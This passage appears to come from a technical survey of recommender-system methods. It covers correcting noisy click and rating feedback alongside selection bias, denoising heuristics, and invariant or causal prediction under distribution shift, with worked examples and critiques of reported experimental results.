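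P(recorded like) = (1 − FN) · P(true like) + FP · P(true dislike) = FP + (1 − FN − FP) · P(true like).

If we know the error rates, we can calculate the true like rate from the observed one. With a false negative rate of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 0.1, an observed like rate of 0.45 implies a true rate of (0.45 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.5.

Selective observation complicates this. In the previous section's example, half of the hundred people are fans of an item, and on average 40 fans and 10 others leave a rating. With the error rates above, 32 of the fans' ratings and one of the others' are recorded as likes, so the log holds 33 likes among 50 ratings.

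| Correction applied | Estimated share of likers |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Error rates only | 80% |
| Propensities only | 45% |
| Both | 50% |

Correcting only the errors in clicks and ratings makes the estimate worse here, because the two biases had partly cancelled each other out. An engineer who corrects one bias and sees the estimate change cannot tell from the log whether it moved closer to the true value.

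### The corrected loss

Training needs a loss for each user-item pair, and the true preference that should go into it is hidden. Li, Zheng and colleagues use a substitute loss from earlier work on noisy labels, chosen so that its average over the possible recording errors equals the true loss. Write ℓ(1) for the loss of a given prediction if the user likes the item and ℓ(0) if not, and c(1) and c(0) for the substitutes to use when the log shows a like or a dislike. The requirement gives one equation for users who truly like the item and one for users who don't:

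- (1 − FN) · c(1) + FN · c(0) = ℓ(1)
- FP · c(1) + (1 − FP) · c(0) = ℓ(0)

The solution is

- c(1) = [ (1 − FP) · ℓ(1) − FN · ℓ(0) ] / (1 − FN − FP)
- c(0) = [ (1 − FN) · ℓ(0) − FP · ℓ(1) ] / (1 − FN − FP)

Suppose the recommender predicts a 90% chance of a like and the loss is the squared error, so ℓ(1) = 0.01 and ℓ(0) = 0.81. If 20% of true likes are recorded as dislikes and 10% of true dislikes are recorded as likes, a recorded like has a corrected loss of −0.22 and a recorded dislike has one of 0.92. For a user who truly likes the item, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × 0.92, which equals ℓ(1) = 0.01 when computed with unrounded values.

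The negative value offsets the excessive penalty when a true like is recorded as a dislike. But with the logarithmic loss that many recommenders use, ℓ(0) grows without limit as the predicted chance of a like approaches 100%, so c(1) falls without limit. A flexible model could then keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by memorising recorded likes. The error bound that Li, Zheng and colleagues prove assumes a bounded loss, so it does not cover this case.

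The substitute then takes the place of the observed error in the standard estimators. With o marking the recorded pairs, p̂ the estimated propensity, c the corrected loss and ĉ an imputed value for it, the versions for outcome measurement error (OME) are

- OME-IPS: (1/N) Σ o·c / p̂
- OME-DR: (1/N) Σ [ ĉ + o·(c − ĉ) / p̂ ]

OME-IPS, the inverse propensity version, is unbiased if the propensities and the error rates are correct. OME-DR, the doubly robust version, is unbiased if the error rates are correct and either the propensities or the imputed losses are correct. A third version, OME-EIB, relies on imputation alone. All three assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on whether the rating is recorded, which fails if careless people rate more often.

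Double robustness therefore does not protect against wrong error rates. In the example, an engineer with perfect propensities who swapped the two rates would calculate (0.45 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 36%, which is further from the true 50% than the 45% they would get without noise correction. Noisy records also make the estimate less stable. The error bound contains a factor of 1 / (1 − FN − FP), which is about 1.4 for rates of 0.2 and 0.1 but 5 if both rates are 0.4. This factor is multiplied by another that grows as the smallest propensity shrinks.

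### Reading the error rates off the extremes

The recorded like rate alone doesn't determine the error rates. A recorded rate of 0.45 could come from a true rate of 0.45 with no errors. It could also come from a true rate of 0.5 if 20% of true likes are recorded as dislikes and 10% of true dislikes as likes, or from a true rate of 0.7 if those error rates are 40% and 10%. To choose between such explanations, Li, Zheng and colleagues assume *weak separability*, which means that some user-item pairs have features that make a true like certain and others have features that make a true dislike certain.

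A pair that is certain to be a true like is recorded as a like with probability 1 − FN, and a pair that is certain to be a true dislike is recorded as a like with probability FP. Every other pair falls between these two values, because the probability of a recorded like rises with the probability of a true like. So if a model of the recorded responses gives probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.8, FP is 0.1 and FN is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

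The method first fits propensities with a logistic regression and trains an ordinary debiased model of the recorded responses. It then alternates between two steps. The first updates the recommender with OME-DR and finds the user-item pairs with the highest and lowest predictions. The second resets the error rates FN and FP using the recorded-response model's predictions for those two pairs, then retrains the imputation model. Because the error rates depend on a model that needs correct propensities or imputations, a hidden confounder can distort the corrections for both selection bias and wrong responses.

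Weak separability seems harder to satisfy than Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest. They argue that it needs only one fully reliable positive rating and one fully reliable negative rating among thousands, and that nobody has to know which ones. But the assumption concerns the probability of a like given the recorded features, and one sincere rating doesn't make that probability 100%. In a shop where even the best-matched customers want only 30% of what they are shown, if 20% of true likes are recorded as dislikes and 10% of true dislikes as likes, the highest recorded like rate is 31%. The method would then estimate that 69% of true likes are recorded as dislikes, rather than 20%.

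Finite data cause an error in the opposite direction. The highest prediction among millions of pairs is partly due to chance, so it tends to be too high, which makes the estimate of FN too low. Choosing the extreme pairs with one model and taking their predicted values from another should reduce this error, but some may remain because both models learn from the same log.

### Tests with planted errors

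The main test uses MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings. Li, Zheng and colleagues filled in the missing ratings with matrix factorisation, sorted the user-film pairs and gave each a true like probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They drew true preferences from these probabilities, hid some of the pairs using propensities (probabilities of being observed) based on the star rating, and flipped the remaining responses at rates of 0.2 and 0.1. They also made the propensities less accurate before giving them to the estimators, which had to estimate the loss of six sets of deliberately flawed predictions.

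The table gives the percentage error of the estimated loss for four of the six sets of predictions. The "rotated" predictions are 0.2 too low, except that the least-liked pairs get 0.9. The "scattered" predictions vary randomly around the truth, and the "coarse" ones are always 0.2 or 0.6. The "inflated" predictions are right, except that some pairs with a probability of 0.5 get 0.9.

| Estimator | Rotated | Scattered | Coarse | Inflated |
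|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12.5 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 29.9 |
| Noise correction only, true rates | 2.4 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Inverse propensity | 11.0 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 25.4 |
| OME-IPS, estimated rates | 6.0 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| OME-IPS, true rates | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Doubly robust | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| OME-DR, estimated rates | 5.6 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 10.6 |
| OME-DR, true rates | 0.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

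Correcting both problems works better than correcting either one, provided the error rates are right. With estimated rates, OME-DR still roughly halves the error of the plain doubly robust estimator in three of the four columns. For the inflated predictions, the error is about nine times as large with estimated rates as with true ones, although Li, Zheng and colleagues describe the results with estimated rates as "only slightly worse".

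The experiment's design may explain part of this gap. No pair has a true like probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, so weak separability does not hold. The recorded rates run from 0.17 to 0.73, so even with unlimited data the method would estimate error rates of 0.27 and 0.17 instead of the true 0.2 and 0.1. Correcting with these estimates would stretch the like probabilities from their true range of 0.1 to 0.9 to the full range of 0 to 1. The experiment is therefore a mild test of the method when the assumption fails, and the method still does better than ignoring the noise.

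The paper says it will report results for varying error rates, but all its results use rates of 0.2 and 0.1. Only the share of observed pairs varies, and the estimated rates get closer to the true ones as that share grows. The errors added to the data also occur at the same rates for every pair, as the method assumes.

### Tests on real ratings

Three further tests use real responses. The Coat dataset has 6,960 ratings that 290 shoppers gave to coats they chose themselves and 4,640 ratings of randomly chosen coats. Music has 311,704 ratings of songs that users selected and 54,000 of randomly chosen songs. KuaiRec has 4.7 million records of how much of a video a user watched, covering nearly every pairing of 1,411 users with 3,327 videos. A rating of three or more counts as a like, as does watching a video for at least its full length.

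They give the error rates as 0.2 and 0.1 here too, which implies that they flipped labels themselves, since nobody knows the natural error rates of these datasets. They compared their methods with 21 others, including plain matrix factorisation. The AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing, include these:

| Method | Coat | Music | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.621 |
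| Down-weighting high-loss examples | 0.641 | 0.657 | 0.645 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.636 |
| Doubly robust | 0.633 | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Best of the 21 | 0.641 | 0.662 | 0.665 |
| OME-IPS | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
| OME-DR | 0.651 | 0.671 | 0.662 |

At least one of the new methods beats all 21 on each dataset, by about 0.01 or less, but which one varies. OME-DR leads on Coat and Music but does worse than an older doubly robust method on KuaiRec. On Music, another older method has the best Recall@5, 0.392 against 0.389. OME-EIB has the highest NDCG@5 on Coat, although in the MovieLens test its loss estimates were worse than the naive average for five of the six sets of predictions.

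An accurate loss estimate is evidently not the same as a good ranking. This is because, in the model, if all pairs share the same error rates, a higher true like rate always means a higher recorded one. A recommender that learnt the recorded rates perfectly would therefore put items in the right order without noise correction. AUC, NDCG and Recall depend only on that order, so any improvement in them from noise correction must come from better training on limited data. The correction matters more when a service uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide whether an item is worth showing.

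The test labels are also records of what users did, so they can be wrong too. On KuaiRec, finishing a video is used as the true label, but *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) points out that measures based on the share of a video watched can favour short videos. The real-data tests therefore show that the method copes with errors added on purpose, but the errors already in the data remain in both the training and test sets.

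### Error rates that differ between pairs

Errors can distort the ranking if their rates vary across items. Suppose the usual false negative rate is 0.2 and the usual false positive rate is 0.1. Half of all users like item A, but its prominent place on the page raises its false positive rate to 0.3, so its recorded like rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Item B has the usual rates and 60% of users like it, so its recorded like rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52. A recommender that ranks by recorded like rate will put A above B, even though more users like B. Correcting every item with the same pair of error rates can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order.

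Estimating error rates from the highest and lowest recorded rates also fails when error rates vary. Suppose careful users err 5% of the time in both directions and careless users err far more often. The highest and lowest recorded rates will then come from the careful users, and the method will apply their 5% error rate to everyone.

It is hard to measure how much the error rates vary. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) plots the share of noisy interactions for individual users and items in the MovieLens-1M dataset, treating any rating of three or below as noise, and attributes some noise to users who are wandering. But unequal shares of noise don't prove unequal error rates, because the share also depends on how many items a user likes. If 20% of every user's likes are missed and 10% of their dislikes are recorded as likes, then 11% of the recorded likes are false for a user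 who likes half of all items, and 53% are false for a user who likes a tenth of them.

Data from YouTube Shorts give better reason to doubt that the error rate is uniform. Chang and colleagues trained a model in two parts. The first uses only the video's length, the session and the user's general tendency to respond, and the second uses all the features to learn what the first leaves unexplained. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare events. For likes, the first part alone scored 0.186, the second alone 0.072 and the two together 0.319. This suggests that whether a like is recorded depends heavily on who is watching and in what circumstances, although a user who presses the button often may simply enjoy more videos.

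### Throwing out suspicious clicks

A simpler approach treats each click separately and needs no error rates. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) reports that false clicks tend to have large losses early in training, before the model memorises them. Its adaptive denoising training either drops clicks whose loss exceeds a moving threshold or gives them less weight. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021) presents the loss as a way to estimate the probability that a click is false.

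A large loss only means that the model gave the click a low probability. Suppose a jazz listener clicks a metal track they like, which the model gave a 5% chance, and accidentally taps a chart hit, which it gave 60%. The logarithmic losses are 3.0 for the metal track and 0.5 for the hit, so discarding clicks with a loss above 2 removes the real preference and keeps the accidental tap.

Suppose 20% of true likes are missed and 10% of non-likes are recorded as likes. Among pairs with a true like rate of 5%, the expected recorded rate is 13.5%, and only about 30% of those recorded likes are genuine. The genuine share rises to 89% among pairs with a true rate of 50%. Surprising likes are therefore less reliable, as the heuristic assumes, but dropping them all reduces the estimated rate for the unusual pairs to zero. The correction instead gives (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 5%, because it subtracts the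 expected number of false likes without needing to identify which ones they are.

*Semantics-Aware Denoising* (2026) makes the same kind of judgement from the items' text. It argues that when a steady reader of technology content suddenly clicks on a fashion item, the click is "more likely to be noise than genuine interest". That may well be true of most such clicks, but a new interest also starts with one, so a recommender that discounts them will be slow to adapt when a user's tastes change.

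Giving less weight to interactions with larger losses can also hurt rare items. In *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026) note that even genuine likes of rare items can have large losses, because the model has few examples to learn from. In one snapshot from early in training on Yelp reviews, these likes had larger losses than the noisy interactions. They prove that if losses are generally larger for rare items, any scheme whose weights fall as the loss rises shifts training signal towards popular items. For example, suppose 80% of clicks are on popular items and 20% are on rare ones. If the average weights are 0.9 for popular items and 0.6 for rare ones, the ratio of popular to rare signal rises from 4 to 6.

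Their remedy is to denoise rare items less. If s is an item's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1 and w is the weight from the ordinary denoiser, the new weight is (1 − s) + s·w. A suspicious click still loses weight if the item is popular, but keeps nearly all its weight if the item is obscure.

Whether these corrections help depends on the recommender. The results below are for Recall@50 on Amazon-Book, with low-rated purchases treated as noise and removed from the test set. GMF is a form of matrix factorisation, and LightGCN passes information along the network of users and items.

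| Training method | GMF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 0.122 | 0.177 |
| Dropping high-loss examples | 0.129 | 0.135 |
| Down-weighting high-loss examples | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Popularity-aware weighting | 0.137 | 0.175 |

Dropping high-loss examples slightly helps the weaker model but lowers the recall of the stronger one, LightGCN, by almost a quarter. LightGCN also did best without denoising on Yelp. Zeng and colleagues suggest that spreading information between neighbours already smooths out some of the noise. These results come from single runs, but LightGCN's drops in performance are large.

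### What newer methods add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix*, keep all the data and let error rates differ between pairs. Their method selects the examples with the most confident predictions, treats those predictions as true labels, and trains a second network to predict how the recorded labels deviate from them. They acknowledge that one noisy label per pair can't determine that pair's error rates, so they add manifold regularisation, which generally means assuming that similar pairs have similar rates. Their proof that the classifier converges to the true probabilities also requires the maximum error rate to shrink to zero, so it gives little assurance for a log with substantial noise.

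They planted errors in MovieLens ratings at rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. When a wrong rating was equally likely to be any other star value, the method's average discrepancy was 1.1, against 2.2 for the next best method. When errors always moved a rating to the next value, the discrepancies were nearly equal, at 2.22 against 2.26. Better estimates did not always lead to better recommendations. As the planted rate of random errors rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the discrepancy fell from 2.0 to 0.9, but Recall@10 also fell, from 0.046 to 0.044. On the original MovieLens and Yelp data, the method beat ordinary training with all six recommenders they tried. They leave causal modelling of the noise to future work.

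Chang and colleagues' model comes closer to a causal account of the errors. It treats several signals per view, including watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers, as noisy measurements of one hidden state with three components: how much the user consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive.

Extra signals can make it possible to estimate error rates that can't be estimated from a single label. Three yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the share of true likes and two error rates for each signal. The calculation works only if the signals err independently for a given true preference. A distracted viewer who lets a video run and ignores every button breaks that condition. Chang and colleagues assume the signals are independent given the hidden state, video length,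 session and user.

In their offline comparison with YouTube's existing model, the new model predicted likes better (0.319 against 0.252 on the precision-recall measure) and video completion slightly worse (0.672 against 0.690). It did better on videos longer than a minute and worse on shorter ones. They interpret this as a sign that it had stopped exploiting the fact that short videos are easier to finish. That is plausible, but the model attributes everything that length and user habits can predict to the restricted part. If people really enjoy longer videos more, the model will treat that preference as a measurement error and remove it.

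The OME estimators require a record of which items a user saw, which click logs often lack, and loss-based denoising usually deals only with false positives. *Correct and Weight* (2026) addresses false negatives, the items a user likes but didn't click. It adjusts the training loss by treating unclicked items as a mixture of liked and disliked ones, and it penalises the model less for scoring an unclicked item highly when that item may be a false negative.

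*ANCHOR* (2026) attributes the weakness of existing denoisers to a lack of reliable noise labels, and uses simulated users to generate them. These users are software agents that click out of curiosity or because others clicked, so a denoising model can train on examples known to be noisy or clean. The model learns how the simulated users err, but real users may err at different rates and for different reasons.

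## Mathematical guarantees when the population or setting changes

Propensity weighting and noise correction estimate how well a recommender would do for the users, items and conditions that produced the log. These estimates don't cover changes such as a launch in a new country or a redesigned front page. To handle those, researchers look for an invariant predictor, one whose relation to the response stays the same across settings. A predictor built on the causes of the response has this property under easily stated assumptions. But researchers can't tell from a log alone which features are invariant, and a predictor that also uses other features can do better when the shift is small.

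### Why causes carry over

Suppose a service wants to predict which items a user will click on in its app, and it records two yes-or-no features. The taste feature is whether the item fits the user's taste, which makes people click. The front-page feature is whether the item is on the service's website, where editors feature items that similar users have been clicking on in the app. Taste affects clicks and clicks affect the front page, so

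P(taste, click, front page) = P(taste) · P(click | taste) · P(front page | click).

A new user population changes the first factor, and a new editorial policy changes the third. A predictor based on taste depends only on the second factor, which neither change affects. A predictor based on the front page estimates P(click | front page), which depends on all three factors, so a change in any of them can make the predictor wrong.

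Suppose the taste feature predicts clicks correctly 80% of the time in every setting, and the front-page feature does so 90% of the time in training. Suppose also that half of all user-item pairs lead to a click and that the two features' errors are independent. When the features disagree in training, the front-page feature is right 2.25 times as often as the taste feature, so the predictor with the best training accuracy uses only the front-page feature. The invariant predictor uses only the taste feature.

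| Front-page feature correct | Accuracy following the front page | Accuracy using taste | Click rate when both features point to a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 31% |

If editors start using the front page to promote items that app users ignore, the front-page feature's accuracy might fall to 10%, which is 70 points below the invariant predictor's. If it only falls to 85%, the feature is still 5 points more accurate than the invariant predictor. The shift also makes predicted probabilities wrong (last column). A model fitted to both features would still predict a 97% chance of a click when the true rate had dropped to 31%.

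The formal guarantee is therefore about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) states that the predictor based on the causes has the lowest possible maximum error when arbitrary interventions can change the features. In the example, predicting from the front page could be wrong every time, while predicting from taste is right at least 80% of the time. The guarantee does not imply that taste is the better choice for the shift that actually happens.

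It also requires the response mechanism to stay the same and the features to include all the direct causes, such as the distance to the restaurant in the earlier fast-food example. Even then, average accuracy can change. If taste predicts clicks well for horror fans and badly for everyone else, average accuracy will be lower in a country with fewer horror fans, although the predictions for each kind of user are as good as before.

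Training data must also cover the relevant values of the causes. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) assume that the training environments together contain every value of the causal factors, though not in the same proportions as the new setting. A log without teenagers provides no evidence about how teenagers respond, even if age is a cause of the response and the mechanism never changes.

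### Learning from several environments

Engineers seldom know which features are causes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find an invariant predictor by comparing environments, such as countries or months. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, write it with a function Φ that extracts a representation from the features, and a final step w that turns the representation into a prediction. With Rₑ as the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

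minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best final step for Φ in every training environment.

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) fits the pooled data without this constraint. If each feature and the click are coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error, the best multiplier for a single feature is twice its accuracy minus one. If the front-page feature is right 95% of the time in one training country and 85% in another, its best multiplier is 0.9 in the first and 0.7 in the second, so no single value satisfies the constraint. If the taste feature's best multiplier is 0.6 in both countries, IRM keeps it and drops the front-page feature.

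The constraint is hard to enforce for a neural network because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1‖ ].

If the slope isn't zero, scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the predictor isn't optimal there. In the two-country example, requiring both slopes to be zero is enough to rule out every linear predictor that uses the front page. Apart from a predictor that always returns zero, the only one left gives taste a weight of 0.6.

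IRM can only reject a feature whose relation to the response varies between the training environments. If the front-page feature were right 90% of the time in both countries, the ordinary least-squares predictor would satisfy IRM's constraint. That predictor gives taste a weight of 0.28 and the front page a weight of 0.67, so it would fail badly in a third country where the front page works differently. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, cited by Choraria and colleagues, also found near-optimal solutions to IRMv1 that match IRM on the training environments but do no better than ordinary training on environments that differ greatly from them.

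The method has a different problem when the effect of a real cause changes. Choraria and colleagues give an example in which the response is

y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise,

where c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. For instance, x₂ could be a film's length, if people prefer long films at weekends and short ones on weekdays. IRM drops x₂ because its effect isn't constant. In their example x₁, x₂ and the noise have equal variance, so this doubles the squared error compared with a predictor that knows c.

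Choraria and colleagues propose partial invariance, which applies IRM separately within groups of similar environments, such as weekdays and weekends. This keeps film length as a feature, but it requires knowing which group a new setting belongs to. Without that information, the computation needed to search for the right grouping grows exponentially with the number of environments. They add that ordinary training would probably beat both standard IRM and partial invariance in the simplified setting they analyse, where every feature is a cause.

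Vuong and colleagues explain more generally why methods of this kind often fail to beat ordinary training. They prove that a predictor optimal in all the training environments will generalise if, for example, its representation depends only on the causal factors, or if the training data cover every combination of causal and environmental factors. Nobody can check these conditions with only a few training environments. An algorithm designed to satisfy them may also discard information about the causes, which makes good generalisation impossible. For instance, forcing the representations of users from two countries to be alike could remove a real difference in their tastes.

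### When nobody has labelled the environments

IRM needs to know which environment each record comes from. Several later methods try to work this out from the pooled data, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. Their proof starts with two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no response, with data pooled equally from two environments:

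| | Share of pooled data |
|---|---|
| Both features match the response | 63.75% |
| Only the first matches | 11.25% |
| Only the second matches | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly the percentages below, which show how often each feature matches the response. In process A, the first feature causes the response, and the response affects the second feature. In process B, the two features swap roles.

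| | Process A, environment 1 | Process A, environment 2 | Process B, environment 1 | Process B, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Second feature | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The averages are 75% and 85% under both processes, and the errors of the two features are independent, so the pooled data are identical. But the invariant feature is the first one under process A and the second one under process B. Any algorithm that uses only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. Environment labels would distinguish the two processes. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to a general theorem by showing that, for pooled data from several environments, they can construct a different process that generates the same distribution but has different invariant features.

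They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the digit's shape and colour as the two features. In one dataset the shape has the stable relation to the label, as in process A, and in the other the colour does, as in process B. In the test images, the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
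|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the stable feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then uses it to sort the data into artificial environments for learning invariance. This works if the ordinary model relies on the unstable feature. In both datasets the ordinary model mostly follows colour, because colour matches the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and shape only 75%. EIIL therefore does well when colour is unstable and discards the right feature when colour is stable. It succeeds on the first dataset, which resembles a standard benchmark, because the ordinary model happens to rely on the unstable feature there.

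Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns to divide the data into environments using an extra variable, such as the time or place of each record. It chooses the division under which the current predictor looks least invariant. To measure this, it fits a separate final step of the predictor in each environment and adds up how much each one reduces the loss compared with the shared final step. ZIN then trains the predictor to minimise its own loss plus this total, so the predictor drops features whose relation to the response varies between the inferred environments.

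Recommendation logs usually contain timestamps and often regions, so the extra information is easy to obtain. Choosing which variable to divide the log by still requires judgement. If editors change the front page from month to month while tastes stay the same, dividing the log by month will show that the front-page feature is unreliable. If tastes also change every month, the same division will make the taste feature look unreliable too. If neither relation changes over time, dividing by month won't help distinguish the two features.

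### Which part of a preference is stable?

The same difficulty arises when a recommender tries to separate lasting tastes from passing ones. In *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) consider models in which an unrecorded environment, such as the occasion for a meal, affects only one part of a user's preferences. They prove that even unlimited logged interactions don't determine which part it affects.

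For example, suppose a user's score for noodles is always s = 2, and the score for barbecue is v = 0 on weekdays and v = 1 at weekends. One model could store s as the stable part and v as the sensitive part. Another could store s′ = s + v as its "stable" part and calculate the noodle score as s′ − v. Both models give every dish the same score on every day, so they fit any log equally well. But s′ isn't stable, because it is 2 on weekdays and 3 at weekends. A service that kept only the "stable" part when conditions changed would get different recommendations from the two models.

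The proof covers any invertible linear mixing of the two parts, as long as the step that turns preferences into scores undoes it. It also covers any smooth, invertible relabelling of the environment itself. Wang and colleagues' method, CILER, restricts the model to rule out both:

- The distribution of the environment, given the user's recorded features, must belong to a chosen exponential family, such as the Gaussian or Gamma distributions. Its parameters depend on those features.
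- The sensitive preferences must influence one another through polynomial equations in a fixed order, with coefficients that also depend on the recorded features.

They prove that, under further conditions, all models in this restricted class that fit the log equally well have the same sensitive preferences, apart from their order and an invertible rescaling of each one. The recorded features must vary enough. If the environment has k independent dimensions with m parameters each, the proof requires at least mk + 1 feature values whose effects on the parameters are sufficiently different. A seven-dimensional Gaussian environment, with a mean and a variance for each dimension, would need 15. The distribution family, the maximum degree of the polynomials and the order of the equations must also be correct.

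Finally, the distribution of users' underlying item scores must be recoverable from their interactions. This condition is hard to meet when logs are sparse. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues use, the average user has about five interactions with a catalogue of 7,189 items.

The guarantee for a new setting assumes shared support, meaning that every kind of user there also appears in training, and that no kind is more than B times as common as it was in training. If a group makes up 2% of training users and 20% of new ones, B must be at least 10. The extra prediction loss in the new setting is then provably no larger than the average error in the inferred environment distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. That error can be up to B times as large in the new setting as in training. Everything except the mix of recorded features must stay the same, including how the environment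 depends on those features and how it affects preferences.

Under this assumption, though, the ambiguity between stable and sensitive preferences doesn't affect prediction. If the distribution of interactions given the recorded features is fixed, two models that agree on it in training also agree after the shift, however they divide the preferences. CILER bases its recommendations on both kinds of preference, so with a large log it can predict well without dividing them correctly. The restrictions may still make the model easier to learn from limited data, and the experiments are best read as a test of that.

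Wang and colleagues compared CILER with 13 other methods on three datasets. The users' recorded features shift in a synthetic dataset, while data from the Chinese delivery service Meituan shift between weekdays and weekends, and Yelp reviews shift between regions. CILER scored highest on both Recall and NDCG at both list lengths tested on every dataset. The table shows Recall at the longer length, along with results for versions of CILER that lack one component.

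| Method | Synthetic | Meituan | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 13 other methods | 0.148 | 0.058 | 0.199 |
| CILER | 0.163 | 0.073 | 0.205 |
| Without the restricted environment distribution | 0.153 | 0.067 | 0.186 |
| Without the polynomial equations | 0.152 | 0.055 | 0.188 |
| One environment state instead of an average over many | 0.144 | 0.068 | 0.190 |
| Without the gate | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.193 |

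The gains over the best competitor are about 10%, 26% and 3%. They are notable because the strongest competitors used information that CILER did not. One updates itself using interactions from the new setting, and another requires labels for time periods. Removing either restriction lowers CILER's scores, which suggests that both help. However, on the synthetic data, scores fall further when the gate is removed. The gate is a set of weights that can switch off parts of the representation, and it is not part of the theory. In separate paired tests, its effect was statistically significant for only one metric on one dataset, so the smaller differences in the table may be partly due to chance.

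CILER can also still lose much of its recall under a shift. On Meituan, its Recall@50 is 0.115 when training and test data come from the same distribution and 0.050 after the shift. On the synthetic data, Recall@20 falls from 0.371 to 0.163. Recall stays nearly the same only on Yelp. These comparisons are rough because the test sets differ.

The Meituan test may not satisfy the method's assumptions either. Wang and colleagues introduce this dataset as a case where preferences change between weekdays and weekends although the user and the items stay the same, but they don't give CILER the variable that separates the two. Unless other recorded features account for that change, the response mechanism given the features changes, which the theory excludes. CILER's good result on this test is useful evidence about its performance, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

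Simulations with known environments test the recovery of hidden variables more directly. With a finite sample, the recovered variables explained only 45% of the variance in the true ones, even when the recorded features varied as much as the theorem requires. They explained 36% when the features varied too little. Recovery got worse as the number of hidden variables grew.

### A few responses from the new setting

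A service that launches in a new country soon gets some responses there, which can help it choose between an invariant predictor and one that uses every feature. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) calculate how many responses are needed to make this choice. They study linear regression rather than recommenders, but a recommender faces the same choice.

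Their example has two causes of the response, x₁ and x₂, and two effects, x₃ and x₄:

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, x₃ = y + noise, x₄ = y + noise,

where each noise term has variance 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the features x₃ and x₄ are three independent estimates of y, each with a squared error of 1. Averaging all three gives an error of 1/3, while using only the causes gives 1. In the new setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ all increase by an extra amount t, but the mechanism for x₄ stays the same. The shift in the causes does no harm because y responds to them as before. The shift in x₃ moves the average of the three estimates by t/3, so the errors become

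- all features: 1/3 + t²/9
- causes only: 1
- causes and x₄: 1/2

The best invariant predictor uses x₄ as well as the causes, since an effect is as reliable as a cause if its mechanism doesn't change. The predictor with all features is still better for shifts below about 1.22 and worse for larger shifts.

Kostin and colleagues assume that there is plenty of data from the old setting and a list of candidate predictors, each trained on a different set of features that might be invariant. Their algorithm uses responses from the new setting to reject candidates that are clearly worse than a model trained on those responses alone. It then repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and rejects any that are too far from the combination. If one candidate has a very low error, the algorithm can match it when the gap in target risk, meaning expected error in the new setting, between it and every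 other candidate is at least roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of target samples).

This formula leaves out a constant, and the result requires a minimum sample size that grows with the number of features. With eight candidates and 200 responses, the ratio is about 0.01. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new responses would generally require a gap proportional to the square root of the ratio, which is about 0.1 here.

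They also prove that when there are two candidates and the gap is too small for the sample, no method can reliably exploit the better one, even with unlimited data from the old setting. For every algorithm, there are cases where its error exceeds the best achievable by at least an eighth of the gap, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. This lower bound matches the formula's dependence on sample size, but whether the logarithm of the number of candidates is necessary is still open.

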